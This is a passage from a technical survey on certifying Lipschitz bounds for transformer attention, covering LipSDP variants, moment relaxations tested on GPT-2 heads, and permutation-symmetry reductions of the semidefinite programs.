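The value matrix has to equal $A$. The sum is then the gradient of the function $\log\sum_j e^{x^\top Ay_j}$, which is convex, and the layer takes one step of gradient descent on it. If the query moves, the derivative of the new $x$ is $I-\eta C$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors $Ay_j$ under the attention weights. Let $M$ be the greatest length of any $Ay_j$. The eigenvalues of $C$ lie between 0 and $M^2$, so for

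$$0\le\eta\le \frac{2}{M^2}$$

the eigenvalues of $I-\eta C$ lie between $-1$ and 1. The layer then never increases the distance between two queries that read the same context, whatever the length of that context.

In the earlier example with context $0, 10, -10$ and $A=1$, the variance for a query at 0 is 66.7, which made ordinary attention very sensitive. Since $M=10$, $\eta$ can be at most 0.02. At that value the derivative is $1-0.02\times66.7\approx-0.33$, so the large variance now shrinks the query's movement. Feed-forward layers of the same type, $x-\tau W^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$ with $\tau\le2/\|W\|^2$, also have Lipschitz constant 1, so a stack of these layers has constant 1 in the query at any depth.

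This covers a separate query reading a fixed document, as long as the document doesn't read the query. In ordinary self-attention, every token is also part of the context. For changes in the context, Furuya and colleagues prove only that a finite constant exists. It depends on the set of allowed tokens and on the depth, but not on $n$. They measure such changes by the average distance the tokens move, so moving one token of $n$ by $\epsilon$ counts as only $\epsilon/n$. *Stability of Measure-to-Measure Transformers on Sub-Gaussian Data* (2026) gives an explicit constant for the ordinary attention formula. With query and context in the same ball and the other matrices of norm 1, this constant is at most $(1+a)e^{4a}$, or $2.6\times10^{18}$ for $a=10$.

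The max-token norm gives a better constant for the layer of Furuya and colleagues. By the softmax inequality, moving every context token by at most $\epsilon$ changes the output by at most $\eta\|A\|(1+a)\,\epsilon$. At the largest step allowed for the whole ball, this bound is $(2+2/a)\,\epsilon$. Adding the query's movement gives a constant of $3+2/a$ for self-attention, or 3.2 for $a=10$, compared with 22 for ordinary attention with a residual connection. If $a$ stays at 10 throughout, the constant for twelve layers is at most $1.2\times10^{6}$ instead of $1.3\times10^{16}$. The bound still grows exponentially with depth, but much more slowly.

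Limiting sensitivity in this way makes the layer weaker. Its attention part can move a token by at most $\eta M\le 2/M$. At the largest step for the whole ball, this limit is $2R/a$, which is a fifth of the radius for $a=10$ and 2% or less for the values of $a$ in the trained BERT and GPT-2 models. Furuya and colleagues also note that a practical certificate needs the set of tokens that can reach each layer, which is difficult to estimate. They mention a design then under review, *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence*, which starts from a similar idea but solves a small optimization problem in each layer instead of taking the explicit step.

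### Does a small constant make a network less capable?

A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself limit which answers a classifier can give. Dividing all its scores by 1,000 divides the constant by 1,000 and changes none of its answers. It also divides the margins by 1,000, so the certified radius stays the same. The objection to all of these designs, that a network with limited sensitivity can't compute much, is therefore worth considering only as a claim that such a network can't combine large margins with a small constant.

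Furuya and colleagues answer part of it with an approximation theorem. The theorem covers any function of a query and a context that outputs one number and has constant 1 in the query and some constant $C$ in the context. On a bounded, closed set of tokens, a network made of their layers can approximate any such function to within any chosen error while respecting both constants itself. The proof uses the general principle that a family of functions can approximate everything in such a class if it contains the maximum and minimum of any two of its members and if, for any two points and any two permitted values, some member takes those values at those points. Furuya and colleagues show that their networks have both properties. Taking a maximum or minimum requires an order, which vectors don't have, so the theorem doesn't cover networks with several outputs.

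So using these layers doesn't exclude any function of this kind. But the theorem doesn't establish how many layers or coordinates the approximation needs, or whether training would find it. The networks also begin and end with linear maps of unrestricted norm, and the theorem selects only those networks whose overall constants are small enough. The product of such a network's layer bounds could still be far above 1, in which case it wouldn't certify that the network is safe.

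The drop from 39.4% to 21.2% in the experiments of Newhouse and colleagues shows that one training method, with one way of computing the bound, loses much of its accuracy when the certified bound is held to 10. Another language model with a true constant of 10 might predict better, because the cap on the weights restricts the certificate, which may be far above the true constant. Among small image networks without attention, they found two with the same accuracy of 45% but certified bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, and the one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under attack. It is still unknown how much of the language model's drop in accuracy comes from the bounding method, and a sharper way to combine the layers' bounds would help to find out.

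## How the semidefinite certificate grows with the number of tokens

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, gives sharper bounds for feed-forward networks by putting all layers into one matrix inequality instead of multiplying the layers' bounds. With attention, the matrix in that inequality grows with the number of tokens.

### LipSDP and its three variants

For a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices $W_1, W_2, W_3$ and an activation function whose slope lies between 0 and 1, the inequality is

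$$\begin{pmatrix} I & -W_1^\top\Lambda_1 & 0 & 0\\ -\Lambda_1W_1 & 2\Lambda_1 & -W_2^\top\Lambda_2 & 0\\ 0 & -\Lambda_2W_2 & 2\Lambda_2 & -W_3^\top\\ 0 & 0 & -W_3 & \rho I\end{pmatrix}\succeq 0 .$$

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) uses this form. The diagonal matrices $\Lambda_1$ and $\Lambda_2$ contain the neurons' multipliers, and $\sqrt\rho$ is again the certified constant. Each additional hidden layer adds a row and column of blocks. The side length of the matrix is the total number of input coordinates, neurons and output coordinates.

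Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three variants of LipSDP that use different numbers of multipliers. LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer, LipSDP-Neuron uses one per neuron, and LipSDP-Network adds one for each pair of neurons.

Sharing a multiplier between neurons can make the bound much worse. For example, the network with inputs $x_1, x_2$ and outputs $0.1\,\varphi(10x_1)$ and $10\,\varphi(0.1x_2)$, where $\varphi$ is ReLU, has Lipschitz constant 1 because each output moves at most as far as its own input. With separate multipliers, the SDP returns exactly 1. With one multiplier for both neurons, it returns about 50, because the two neurons need multipliers of very different sizes. The product of the layer norms gives a bound of 100.

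Sharing one multiplier among all the neurons also saves only a modest amount of time, because the matrix stays the same size. For a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 neurons, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 735 seconds with a separate multiplier for each neuron and 473 seconds with a shared one, about a third less. From 500 to 3,000 neurons, the time rose 141-fold with separate multipliers and 166-fold with a shared one, so in both cases it grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power 2.8.

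They also certified a network with 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the bounds of the pieces, but this brings back some of the looseness of the product rule. Syed and Hu still describe scaling LipSDP to very large networks as an open question.

### Why the per-pair variant is invalid

LipSDP-Network was supposed to be the most accurate variant. Its extra constraints use the fact that all neurons apply the same function. Suppose the inputs of two neurons change by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ and their outputs by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. The variant assumes that

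$$(\delta_1-\delta_2)\,\big((\Delta_1-\Delta_2)-(\delta_1-\delta_2)\big)\;\ge\;0 .$$

In particular, the neuron whose input rises more could then never have the smaller rise in output. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, give a counterexample with ReLU. One neuron's input rises from $-1.5$ to 0, and its output stays at 0. The other's input rises from 0 to 1, and its output rises by 1. The left side is then $-1\times(0.5+1)=-1.5$. (Their normalization doubles this to $-3$. The paper prints $-2$, but only the sign matters.)

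They also show how badly the resulting certificate can fail. The network

$$f(x)=\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-\tfrac12$$

closely resembles a cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, and its slope at $x=1$ is about $-0.93$. Any change in $x$ changes the arguments of both neurons equally, so $\Delta_1-\Delta_2=0$. The assumed inequality becomes $-(\delta_1-\delta_2)^2\ge0$, which forces $\delta_1=\delta_2$. The output would then never move, and the SDP accepts every positive number as a Lipschitz bound, however small.

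An invalid certificate of this kind can look exceptionally tight. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the bounds from their tightest variant almost matched a simple lower bound, but that match is no longer evidence for the variant. Later methods, including *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), use diagonal multipliers to avoid the problem.

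Some couplings between neurons are valid but need a separate proof. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) derives constraints that couple several ReLUs. On a small two-layer network, they lower the certified bound by about 6%, from 1.2528 to 1.1817.

### What attention adds

An attention layer with $n$ tokens has $n^2$ scores and $n^2$ weights in every head. For one row of the softmax, let $\Delta_j$ be the change in score $j$ and $\delta_j$ the change in weight $j$. The softmax is the gradient of a convex function, and Fazlyab and colleagues derive from this the quadratic constraint

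$$\sum_{j=1}^n \delta_j\,(\Delta_j-\delta_j)\;\ge\;0 .$$

Since the softmax has Lipschitz constant ½, the inequality still holds with $\tfrac12\Delta_j$ in place of $\Delta_j$. The inequality gives one constraint and one multiplier per row, so a head has $n$ of each.

LipSDP-Neuron would instead use a multiplier for every score, $n^2$ in total. These separate constraints are not valid for softmax, because individual terms of the sum can be negative. For example, if two keys start with equal scores and the first score rises by 0.1 while the second rises by 1, the first weight falls from 0.5 to 0.289 and its term is about $-0.066$. One way to get valid separate constraints is to write the softmax as exponentials, a sum and a division. Each exponential depends on a single score, and if that score lies between $-a$ and $a$, the exponential's slope lies between $e^{-a}$ and $e^{a}$. The division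 needs additional constraints.

A richer certificate could couple all the scores in a row through a symmetric matrix of multipliers. That takes $n(n+1)/2$ multipliers for each row and $n\cdot n(n+1)/2$ for the head:

| Tokens | One multiplier per row | One per score | A symmetric matrix per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 256 | 2,176 |
| 128 | 128 | 16,384 | 1,056,768 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 537,395,200 |

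The last column counts only the entries. As with pairs of neurons, someone would first have to prove which of these matrices give valid constraints for the softmax.

The matrix inequality grows as well. LipSDP needs a row for each neuron's output but none for its input, because the input is a linear function of the previous layer's output. An attention score is a product of two tokens, so it needs its own row. The scores and attention weights of one head add $2n^2$ rows, or 512 rows for 16 tokens, about 33,000 for 128 and 2.1 million for 1,024.

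Sulehman and Mu (2024), in *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs*, give the cost of solving such a problem with an interior-point method, the standard type of solver. Let $N$ be the side of the matrix and $K$ the number of equality constraints, which corresponds to the number of multipliers in a matrix inequality. One iteration takes time of order

$$N^3K+N^2K^2+K^3$$

and memory of order $N^2+K^2$. Storing a $K\times K$ table of eight-byte numbers takes 8.8 terabytes when $K$ is 1,048,576, the number of scores at 1,024 tokens. According to Sulehman and Mu, ordinary computers reach their limits when $N$ is more than a few hundred and $K$ more than a few thousand. The 3,000-neuron example shows that a favorable structure can push these limits further, but not to millions of rows.

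The count is much smaller for a single output position, which has only $n$ scores and $n$ weights, one of each per token. One position is enough in a language model's final layer.

### A moment relaxation for one output

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, by Masoud Ataei, develops a semidefinite certificate for this smaller problem, covering one head and one output position $i$. Each token may move within its own ball, so $x_j=x_j^0+u_j$, where $x_j^0$ is the original token and the change $u_j$ has length at most $r$, though the radius may differ between tokens. The certificate gives an upper bound on the output along one chosen direction, and repeating the calculation for the opposite direction gives the lower bound.

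If $p_j$ is the weight of token $j$ and $h_j$ is the component of its value in the chosen direction, the output to maximize is $\sum_j p_jh_j$. Here $h_j=h_j^0+g_j^\top u_j$ is a linear function of the change in the token. Two kinds of products of unknowns make the problem difficult:

- The score of token $j$ contains $u_i^\top A^\top u_j$, a product of the query's change and the key's change.
- The output contains $p_j\,g_j^\top u_j$, a product of a weight and a change in the token that receives it.

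The relaxation treats these products as separate variables. It collects all the unknowns in one vector $\xi=(u_1,\dots,u_n,p_1,\dots,p_n)$ and introduces a vector $\mu$ in place of $\xi$ and a symmetric matrix $S$ in place of the table of products $\xi\xi^\top$. Both the scores and the output are linear in $\mu$ and $S$. The remaining task is to tie $S$ to $\mu$. The condition $S=\mu\mu^\top$ would be exact but isn't convex, so the relaxation requires only that the moment matrix be positive semidefinite:

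$$\begin{pmatrix}1&\mu^\top\\ \mu&S\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

This is equivalent to requiring $S-\mu\mu^\top$ to be positive semidefinite, as if $\mu$ were the mean of a random vector and $S-\mu\mu^\top$ its covariance matrix. Every actual input satisfies the condition with zero covariance, and the relaxation also allows other matrices, so its maximum is at least the true maximum and is a valid certificate.

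A small example shows how much freedom remains. Take two keys and a fixed query. One key has a single coordinate $u$ between $-0.1$ and 0.1, and its score exceeds the other key's by $2u$. Its weight $p$ then lies between about 0.45 and 0.55. At the midpoint, with $\mu_u=0$ and $\mu_p=0.5$, the true product $pu$ is 0. In the relaxation, the variable for this product can be as large as the standard deviation of $u$ times that of $p$. The first is at most 0.1. To limit the second, Ataei multiplies the two interval constraints of the weight:

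$$(p-0.45)(0.55-p)\ge0\qquad\text{becomes}\qquad S_{pp}\le \mu_p-0.2475 .$$

At $\mu_p=0.5$, this limits the variance $S_{pp}-\mu_p^2$ to 0.0025 and the standard deviation to 0.05. The product can therefore be wrong by at most $0.1\times0.05=0.005$. Halving the radius halves both factors, so this bound falls to about a quarter of its value.

A simpler constraint, $S_{pp}\le\mu_p$, also holds for every weight between 0 and 1. But it allows a standard deviation of 0.5 at any radius, so the possible error is ten times larger, at 0.05, and halving the radius only halves it. In Ataei's tests on small artificial heads, the gap grew almost exactly as the square of the radius with the interval constraint, and as the radius to a power between 1.10 and 1.35 with the simpler one.

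### The softmax inside the relaxation

The softmax requires one more approximation. Let $\tau$ be the logarithm of the sum of all $e^{s_l}$, so that $t_j=s_j-\tau$ is the logarithm of the weight. The exact relation $p_j=e^{t_j}$ describes a curve, which isn't a convex set. The relaxation replaces it with two inequalities:

$$e^{t_j}\;\le\;p_j\;\le\;\ell_j(t_j).$$

The lower inequality describes the region above the exponential curve. This region is convex, and solvers can represent it exactly with the exponential cone. In the upper inequality, $\ell_j$ is the secant, the straight line joining the ends of the curve over the interval of possible $t_j$ values. For weights between 0.45 and 0.55, the secant is at most 0.0025 above the curve. Halving the width of the interval reduces this maximum gap to about a quarter, or 0.0006.

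The full calculation therefore has four steps:

1. Bound each score over all permitted changes. Ataei does this with a small semidefinite program for each key, which takes a fraction of a second.
2. Convert the score intervals into intervals for the weights and their logarithms, which define the secants.
3. Maximize the output $\sum_j(\mu_{p_j}h_j^0+g_j^\top S_{p_ju_j})$ subject to the moment condition, the softmax inequalities, the ball constraints and the rule that the weights sum to one.
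4. Turn the solver's approximate answer into a proven bound.

Multiplying valid constraints together gives further constraints for the third step. For example, multiplying $\sum_jp_j=1$ by any unknown gives another linear equation in $\mu$ and $S$.

The last step matters because solvers stop before they reach the exact optimum, and a value slightly below the optimum may not be a certificate. In a preliminary run on artificial heads, the solver's value was below that of a feasible point in 230 of 60,154 cases, by up to 0.00066. Ataei therefore uses the solver's multipliers only as a starting point. Any permitted multipliers give a valid upper bound once the formula corrects for the constraints they slightly violate. On GPT-2, this raised the solver's value by a median of only $2\times10^{-7}$. It also let him stop the solver earlier, which cut the time to a fifth.

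He adds an allowance for rounding errors in this calculation. The allowance is generous but has not been formally proven sufficient, so the result is somewhat short of a fully rigorous computer proof.

### The size of the moment matrix

A GPT-2 head reads a token's 768 coordinates only through a query, a key and a value with 64 coordinates each. Changes that affect none of these 192 numbers cannot affect the head's output. Ataei proves that removing them changes neither the true worst case nor the relaxation's value. Each key then contributes 192 coordinates and one weight to the vector of unknowns, or 193 entries instead of 769. This makes the moment matrix about 16 times smaller, but its side still grows with every key:

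$$N=1+193\,n .$$

Ataei solved the relaxation for output positions with 5, 9 and 13 keys, where the vector has 965, 1,737 and 2,509 entries. The median times were 22, 115 and 382 seconds on four processor threads.

The times fit a cubic trend. An interior-point method repeatedly factors matrices of side $N$, and factoring a dense matrix takes about $N^3$ operations. Going from 5 to 13 keys made the vector 2.6 times as long and multiplied the measured time by 17.4, close to $2.6^3 \approx 17.6$. Three sizes are not much evidence, though, and the time grew as a power of 2.8 between 5 and 9 keys and 3.3 between 9 and 13.

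The cubic trend probably underestimates the growth for long contexts, because the number of constraints $K$ also grows with the number of keys. Multiplying the equation $\sum_jp_j=1$ by each of the $193n$ unknowns gives $193n$ equations. In the formula of Sulehman and Mu, $N^3K$ and $N^2K^2$ then grow as the fourth power of $n$, though a solver that exploits the structure of the constraints may do better.

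The last two rows of this table are arithmetic, not measurements. They assume the cubic trend from 13 keys onward. The storage column counts one triangle of the symmetric matrix at eight bytes per entry, in every row:

| Keys | Side of the moment matrix | One triangle of the matrix | Time for one solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 966 | 3.7 MB | 22 seconds |
| 9 | 1,738 | 12 MB | 115 seconds |
| 13 | 2,510 | 25 MB | 382 seconds |
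| 128 | 24,705 | 2.4 GB | about 4 days |
| 1,024 | 197,633 | 156 GB | about 6 years |

With the exponent of 3.3 seen between 9 and 13 keys, the last entry would be about 19 years. A context of 1,024 tokens is short for a current language model.

Solvers also need much more memory than the matrix takes up. Ataei's runs used less than 18 GB, but at 13 keys, 18 GB is about 700 times the size of one triangle of the matrix. At the same ratio, the limit for 1,024 keys would be about 110 terabytes.

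Memory use also depends heavily on how the software states the problem. Some modeling tools turn each entry of the moment matrix into an equality constraint before passing the relaxation to the solver. At 9 keys, this produces about 1.5 million constraints, and a single solve exhausted 186 GB of memory, which is consistent with the $K^2$ term in the memory formula.

These numbers are for one position, one head and one direction. Without a mask, a single relaxation for all positions of a head would have $192n$ token coordinates and $n^2$ weights. Beyond 192 tokens, the weights outnumber the coordinates, so the side of the matrix starts to grow with the square of the context length and its storage with the fourth power. At 1,024 tokens, the side would be about 1.2 million, and storing one triangle of the matrix would take 6.2 terabytes.

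### Why the gap need not grow with length

The accuracy of the relaxation behaves quite differently. Ataei proves a limit on the gap, the distance between the certificate and the true worst case. Let $\Delta$ be the width of the widest score interval, $B$ half the range of the values $h_j$ over all tokens, and $\nu$ the furthest that any one value can move from its original position. With equal radii and $\eta=\|A\|r^2$, the gap is at most

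$$B\Big((2+\eta)\,\tfrac{\Delta^2}{2}\,e^{\Delta}+\eta\Big)+\nu\,\sinh\Delta .$$

The term with $\Delta^2$ covers the distance between the exponential and its secant. The separate $\eta$ term covers errors in the query-key product, and the last term covers errors in the weight-value products. Both $\Delta$ and $\nu$ shrink in proportion to the radius, and $\eta$ shrinks with its square, so the whole bound is second order in the radius. For $B=1$, $\Delta=0.1$, $\eta=0.0025$ and $\nu=0.05$, the bound is 0.0186, and halving the radius lowers it to 0.0045.

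The number of keys does not appear, even though the relaxation makes a separate error for every key. This is because the weights always sum to one. If every score lies in an interval of width at most $\Delta$, no weight can exceed $e^\Delta$ times its value at the midpoints or fall below $e^{-\Delta}$ times that value. The widths of all the weight intervals therefore add up to at most

$$e^\Delta-e^{-\Delta}=2\sinh\Delta ,$$

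which is 0.2 for $\Delta=0.1$, whether there are 10 keys or 10,000. The errors in the softmax add up in the same way. With more keys, each weight and its error become smaller on average.

The square of the radius is also the best possible rate for this relaxation. Ataei constructs a head with two keys on which the gap is at least about $0.0077r^2$ for small $r$.

A longer context can still increase the gap indirectly, through $\Delta$, $B$ and $\nu$. These are maxima or ranges over all keys, so adding a key to an otherwise unchanged problem can raise them but never lower them. They stay bounded if the tokens stay in a fixed ball, but the bound may be too large to be useful.

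### Measured gaps on GPT-2

Ataei tested the certificate on all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 model, using five text prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. Each token's normalized vector could move by up to a fixed fraction of its length. The test measured each head's output along the direction of its original output. The relative gap is the certificate's overestimate divided by the difference between the largest and smallest outputs that the permitted changes can produce.

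The table gives median relative gaps. With a varying query, all tokens move, including the one at the output position. With a fixed query, that token does not move, which makes it possible to compute the exact worst case for comparison.

| Permitted change | Varying query, 5 keys | Fixed query, 5 keys | Varying query, 5, 9 and 13 keys together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0093 | – | – |
| 0.2% | 0.019 | 0.0039 | – |
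| 0.5% | 0.048 | 0.010 | – |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.022 | 0.135 |
| 2% | – | 0.048 | 0.212 |

The relative gap grows roughly in proportion to the radius. Theory predicts this because the absolute gap grows with the square of the radius, while the range of outputs grows in proportion to the radius. Ataei also fitted a power law to the absolute gap for each head and prompt, using the three smallest radii with a varying query. The median exponent was 2.04.

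With a varying query, he had to compare the certificate with the largest output a search found. If the search missed a larger output, the true gap is smaller than reported. The search was probably good, since with a fixed query the same kind of search matched the exact worst case almost perfectly.

At a radius of 1%, the median gap is 0.098 for 5 keys alone and 0.135 for the three lengths together, so the gaps at 9 and 13 keys must generally be larger. This is consistent with the formula, because additional keys can widen the ranges of scores and values, but the three positions also attend to different tokens. The experiment can't separate these effects, and 13 keys are too few to show what happens at 1,000.

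The radii are also very small. GPT-2's scores are so sensitive that the accurate second-order behavior is reliable only for changes below about 0.4% of a token's length. At 1%, several keys can already compete for attention in 94% of the cases. In that range, all the methods Ataei tested on artificial heads were loose.

More computation can reduce the gap. Ataei split the set of permitted inputs by whether a chosen score was in the upper or lower half of its interval, and solved the relaxation separately for each part. Up to 24 solves per head lowered the median relative gap from 0.087 to 0.020 for one prompt with 5 keys and a radius of 1%. At 22 seconds each, 24 solves take about 9 minutes. With 13 keys they would take two and a half hours, because every part still needs a moment matrix of almost full size.

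Adding tokens makes this certificate larger, but the effect on accuracy depends on the scores and values of the added tokens. At 1,024 keys, almost 99% of the entries in the certificate's matrix represent products of coordinates from two different tokens, neither of which is the query. These products appear in neither the scores nor the output, and only the positive semidefinite condition links them to the other entries. Using a symmetry among the tokens or splitting the matrix into smaller ones might therefore make most of them unnecessary.

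## Whether interchangeable tokens can shrink the matrix inequality

Attention applies the same rule to every token, so a certificate with separate variables for each token contains a lot of repetition. If the tokens are interchangeable, the certificate can use one set of variables for all of them, and the size of the matrix inequality no longer depends on the context length.

### Averaging over all orders

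Tokens are interchangeable if reordering them leaves the map, the set of permitted inputs and the norm unchanged. Attention without a mask meets the first condition because it is permutation equivariant. The set of all sequences with tokens in a ball of radius $R$ meets the second because every token has the same ball. The Frobenius norm meets the third because it sums the same squares in any order.

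Suppose some multipliers certify the bound $\sqrt\rho$. Reordering the tokens permutes the multipliers and, in the same way, the rows and columns of the matrix. This doesn't change the matrix's eigenvalues, so the reordered multipliers certify the same bound. Since the matrix depends linearly on the multipliers, and an average of positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite, the average of the multipliers over all $n!$ orders also certifies $\sqrt\rho$. Reordering the tokens leaves this average unchanged, so the search for the best certificate only needs to consider multipliers with this symmetry.

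The small network $3\varphi(2x)$ from the first section, applied separately to two tokens, is an example. A token with multiplier $\lambda$ requires $\rho\,(2\lambda-9)\ge4\lambda^2$. Multipliers of 8 and 12 require $\rho$ to be at least 36.6 and 38.4, respectively, so the certificate has $\rho=38.4$. Swapping the multipliers gives the same value. Replacing both with their average, 10, improves the bound to $\rho=36.4$.

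*Facial Reduction for Symmetry Reduced Semidefinite Doubly Nonnegative Programs* (2019) defines this average, called the Reynolds operator, for any group of permutations. The technique is well established outside machine learning. *Invariant semidefinite programs* (2010) applies it to bounds on error-correcting codes, where it shrinks an SDP from exponential to polynomial size in the word length without changing the optimum. *Using real algebraic geometry to solve combinatorial problems with symmetries* (2014) lists other uses, including a relaxation of the traveling salesman problem.

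### Two small blocks instead of one large matrix

Take an $nd\times nd$ matrix $M$ with one $d\times d$ block for each pair of tokens. If reordering the tokens doesn't change $M$, all its diagonal blocks are equal, and so are all its off-diagonal blocks. Call the off-diagonal block $H$ and the diagonal block $G+H$. Then

$$M = I\otimes G+\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\otimes H .$$

The first term puts a copy of $G$ in each diagonal position, and the second puts a copy of $H$ everywhere.

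To test whether $M$ is positive semidefinite, split any vector $z=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ into its mean $\bar z$ and the deviations $w_i=z_i-\bar z$, which sum to zero. The mixed terms cancel, leaving

$$z^\top Mz=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i^\top G\,w_i+n\,\bar z^\top(G+nH)\,\bar z .$$

The mean and the deviations can vary independently, so this is nonnegative for every $z$ exactly when

$$G\succeq0\qquad\text{and}\qquad G+nH\succeq0 .$$

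Two $d\times d$ inequalities replace the single $nd\times nd$ inequality, and $n$ appears in them only as a coefficient. For 1,000 tokens with 64 coordinates each, a general symmetric $nd\times nd$ matrix has about two billion free entries, while $G$ and $H$ together have 4,160. Factoring the two small matrices takes about 500 million times fewer operations than factoring the large one.

A map that mixes each token with the average of all tokens makes a good example:

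$$Y=\alpha X+\beta\,\tfrac{\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top}{n}X,\qquad\text{or}\qquad y_i=\alpha x_i+\beta\bar x .$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the tokens. For $\alpha=\beta=1$, this is uniform attention with a residual connection. The bound $\sqrt\rho$ holds if $\rho\,\|X\|_F^2-\|Y\|_F^2$ is never negative. Writing this as a quadratic form gives

$$G=(\rho-\alpha^2)\,I,\qquad H=-\frac{2\alpha\beta+\beta^2}{n}\,I,\qquad G+nH=\big(\rho-(\alpha+\beta)^2\big)I .$$

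So the smallest valid bound is $\max(|\alpha|,|\alpha+\beta|)$, where $|\alpha|$ is the factor by which the map stretches differences between tokens and $|\alpha+\beta|$ is the factor for a shift common to all tokens. The bound is 2 with the residual connection and 1 for $\alpha=1,\beta=-1$, which subtracts the mean. Both values are exact for any sequence of two or more tokens.

### Scores and weights belong to pairs

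Attention also has a score and a weight for every pair of positions, and reordering the tokens moves both indices of a pair together. This means that the $n\times n$ array of scores doesn't split into just a mean and deviations. It has the following parts:

| Part of the array | Copies | Free numbers in each copy |
|---|---|---|
| Averages: one over the diagonal, one over all other entries | 2 | 1 |
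| Zero-sum lists with one number per token: deviations of the diagonal entries, of the rows and of the columns | 3 | $n-1$ |
| Symmetric remainder, with zeros on the diagonal and row sums of zero | 1 | $n(n-3)/2$ |
| Antisymmetric remainder, with row sums of zero | 1 | $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ |

Only off-diagonal entries count toward the rows and columns. The counts of free numbers add up to $n^2$, so none are missing. For four tokens, the counts are $2+9+2+3=16$.

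A matrix that stays the same under reordering can't link parts of different kinds. For example, a link from a zero-sum list to an average would have to give the same result for every order of the list. Averaging the list over all orders makes every entry zero, so the link must be zero too. A single number describes the link between two copies of the same kind, just as one matrix $G$ described all the deviations before. Both results follow from Schur's lemma.

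Each kind of part therefore contributes one block to the reduced inequality, and the side of the block is the number of copies. Suppose that the certificate has $m$ numbers per token, together with the scores and weights of one head. Each of the $m$ numbers, collected over all tokens, consists of an average and a zero-sum list. The blocks are:

- The averages form a block of size $m+2\cdot2=m+4$.
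- The zero-sum lists form a block of size $m+2\cdot3=m+6$.
- The symmetric remainders of the scores and weights form a block of size 2, and so do the antisymmetric ones.

These sizes hold for every $n\ge4$. With three tokens, the symmetric remainder has no free numbers, so its block disappears. A GPT-2 head uses 192 numbers per token, so the blocks have sizes 196, 198, 2 and 2. At 1,024 tokens, the unreduced matrix would have about 2.3 million rows.

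A usable certificate must also represent the products of weights and values, because the output is a sum of such products. If it represents them as separate signals, each pair gets another 64 numbers in GPT-2. With $q$ numbers per pair, the block sizes are $m+2q$, $m+3q$, $q$ and $q$. For $q=66$, the sizes are 324, 390, 66 and 66, which are still small and independent of $n$.

The multipliers shrink in the same way. With one multiplier per attention row, a single number is enough for the whole head. With one per score, two numbers are enough, because a position's score with itself can differ from its scores with other positions. With a symmetric matrix of multipliers for each row, the 537 million distinct entries across all rows at 1,024 tokens reduce to four numbers. In row $i$, two of these are diagonal entries, one for key $i$ and one shared by all other keys. The other two are off-diagonal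 entries, one for pairs that include key $i$ and one for pairs that don't.

No published work appears to have derived such a reduced matrix inequality for attention. The closest certificate, in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, removes the coordinates that a head doesn't read but keeps separate variables for every key. The block sizes above are therefore only calculated, and the method hasn't been tested. They also don't establish how tight a symmetric certificate would be, which depends on the constraints it includes.

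### Where the same reduction already works

The closest precedent is in distributed optimization, where a network of agents jointly minimizes the average of their private functions. Each agent takes gradient steps on its own function and averages its current solution with those of its neighbors. *Exploiting Agent Symmetries for Performance Analysis of Distributed Optimization Methods* (Colla and Hendrickx, 2024) computes the largest error such an algorithm can have after a given number of steps. The SDP contains the inner products of all the agents' solutions and gradients, so its size grows with the number of agents. For 15 steps of the EXTRA algorithm with 10 agents, the matrix was already $325\times325$.

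If the agents are interchangeable, averaging makes all the diagonal blocks equal and all the off-diagonal blocks equal. Colla and Hendrickx prove that the full matrix is then positive semidefinite exactly when two small matrices are: the diagonal block minus the off-diagonal block ($G$ in the notation above), and the diagonal block plus $n-1$ times the off-diagonal block ($G+nH$).

The analysis also covers agents with different roles. Agents with the same role form a class, and the size of the SDP depends on the number of classes, not the number of agents. Each class with at least two members adds one small inequality for the differences between them. One further matrix, with a row of blocks per class, links the class averages. If every agent has its own role, the SDP does not shrink.

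Colla and Hendrickx need two classes of agents to find the error of the worst agent, for example, because the SDP singles out one agent and treats the rest alike. The size of this SDP stays fixed as the network grows, but its optimal value increases. For the function error after 15 steps of EXTRA, that value grew roughly as $n^{0.92}$ with a constant step size and as $n^{0.67}$ with step sizes tuned to each $n$. They checked these results against the unreduced SDP for small networks.

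Control engineers use related reductions. *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (Majumdar, Hall and Ahmadi, 2019) describes work that exploits exchangeable subsystems to certify the stability of large interconnected systems. Full exchangeability isn't always necessary. *Consensus analysis of large-scale nonlinear homogeneous multi-agent formations with polynomial dynamics* (Massioni and Scorletti, 2016) considers identical agents that can't be swapped freely, because their interactions follow a fixed symmetric matrix $\mathcal P$. Diagonalizing $\mathcal P$ splits the problem into one small inequality for each nonzero eigenvalue. Replacing the list of eigenvalues with an interval that contains them then gives a test whose size doesn't depend on the number of agents.

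The averaging map is a simple case of the same idea. Its matrix $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top/n$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0, which produced the factors $\alpha+\beta$ and $\alpha$. But an attention matrix changes with the input and is rarely symmetric. If it were symmetric, its columns would sum to one like its rows, so assuming symmetry would exclude hubs, which are the worst case.

### Multipliers that use a preserved sum

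Symmetric multipliers have also appeared in certificates for neural networks. Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, study GroupSort, an activation function that sorts the numbers within each group. Sorting never increases the distance between two vectors, and it preserves the sum of the group. From these two properties they derive a constraint with the multiplier matrix

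$$\lambda I+\gamma\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,\qquad\lambda\ge0,$$

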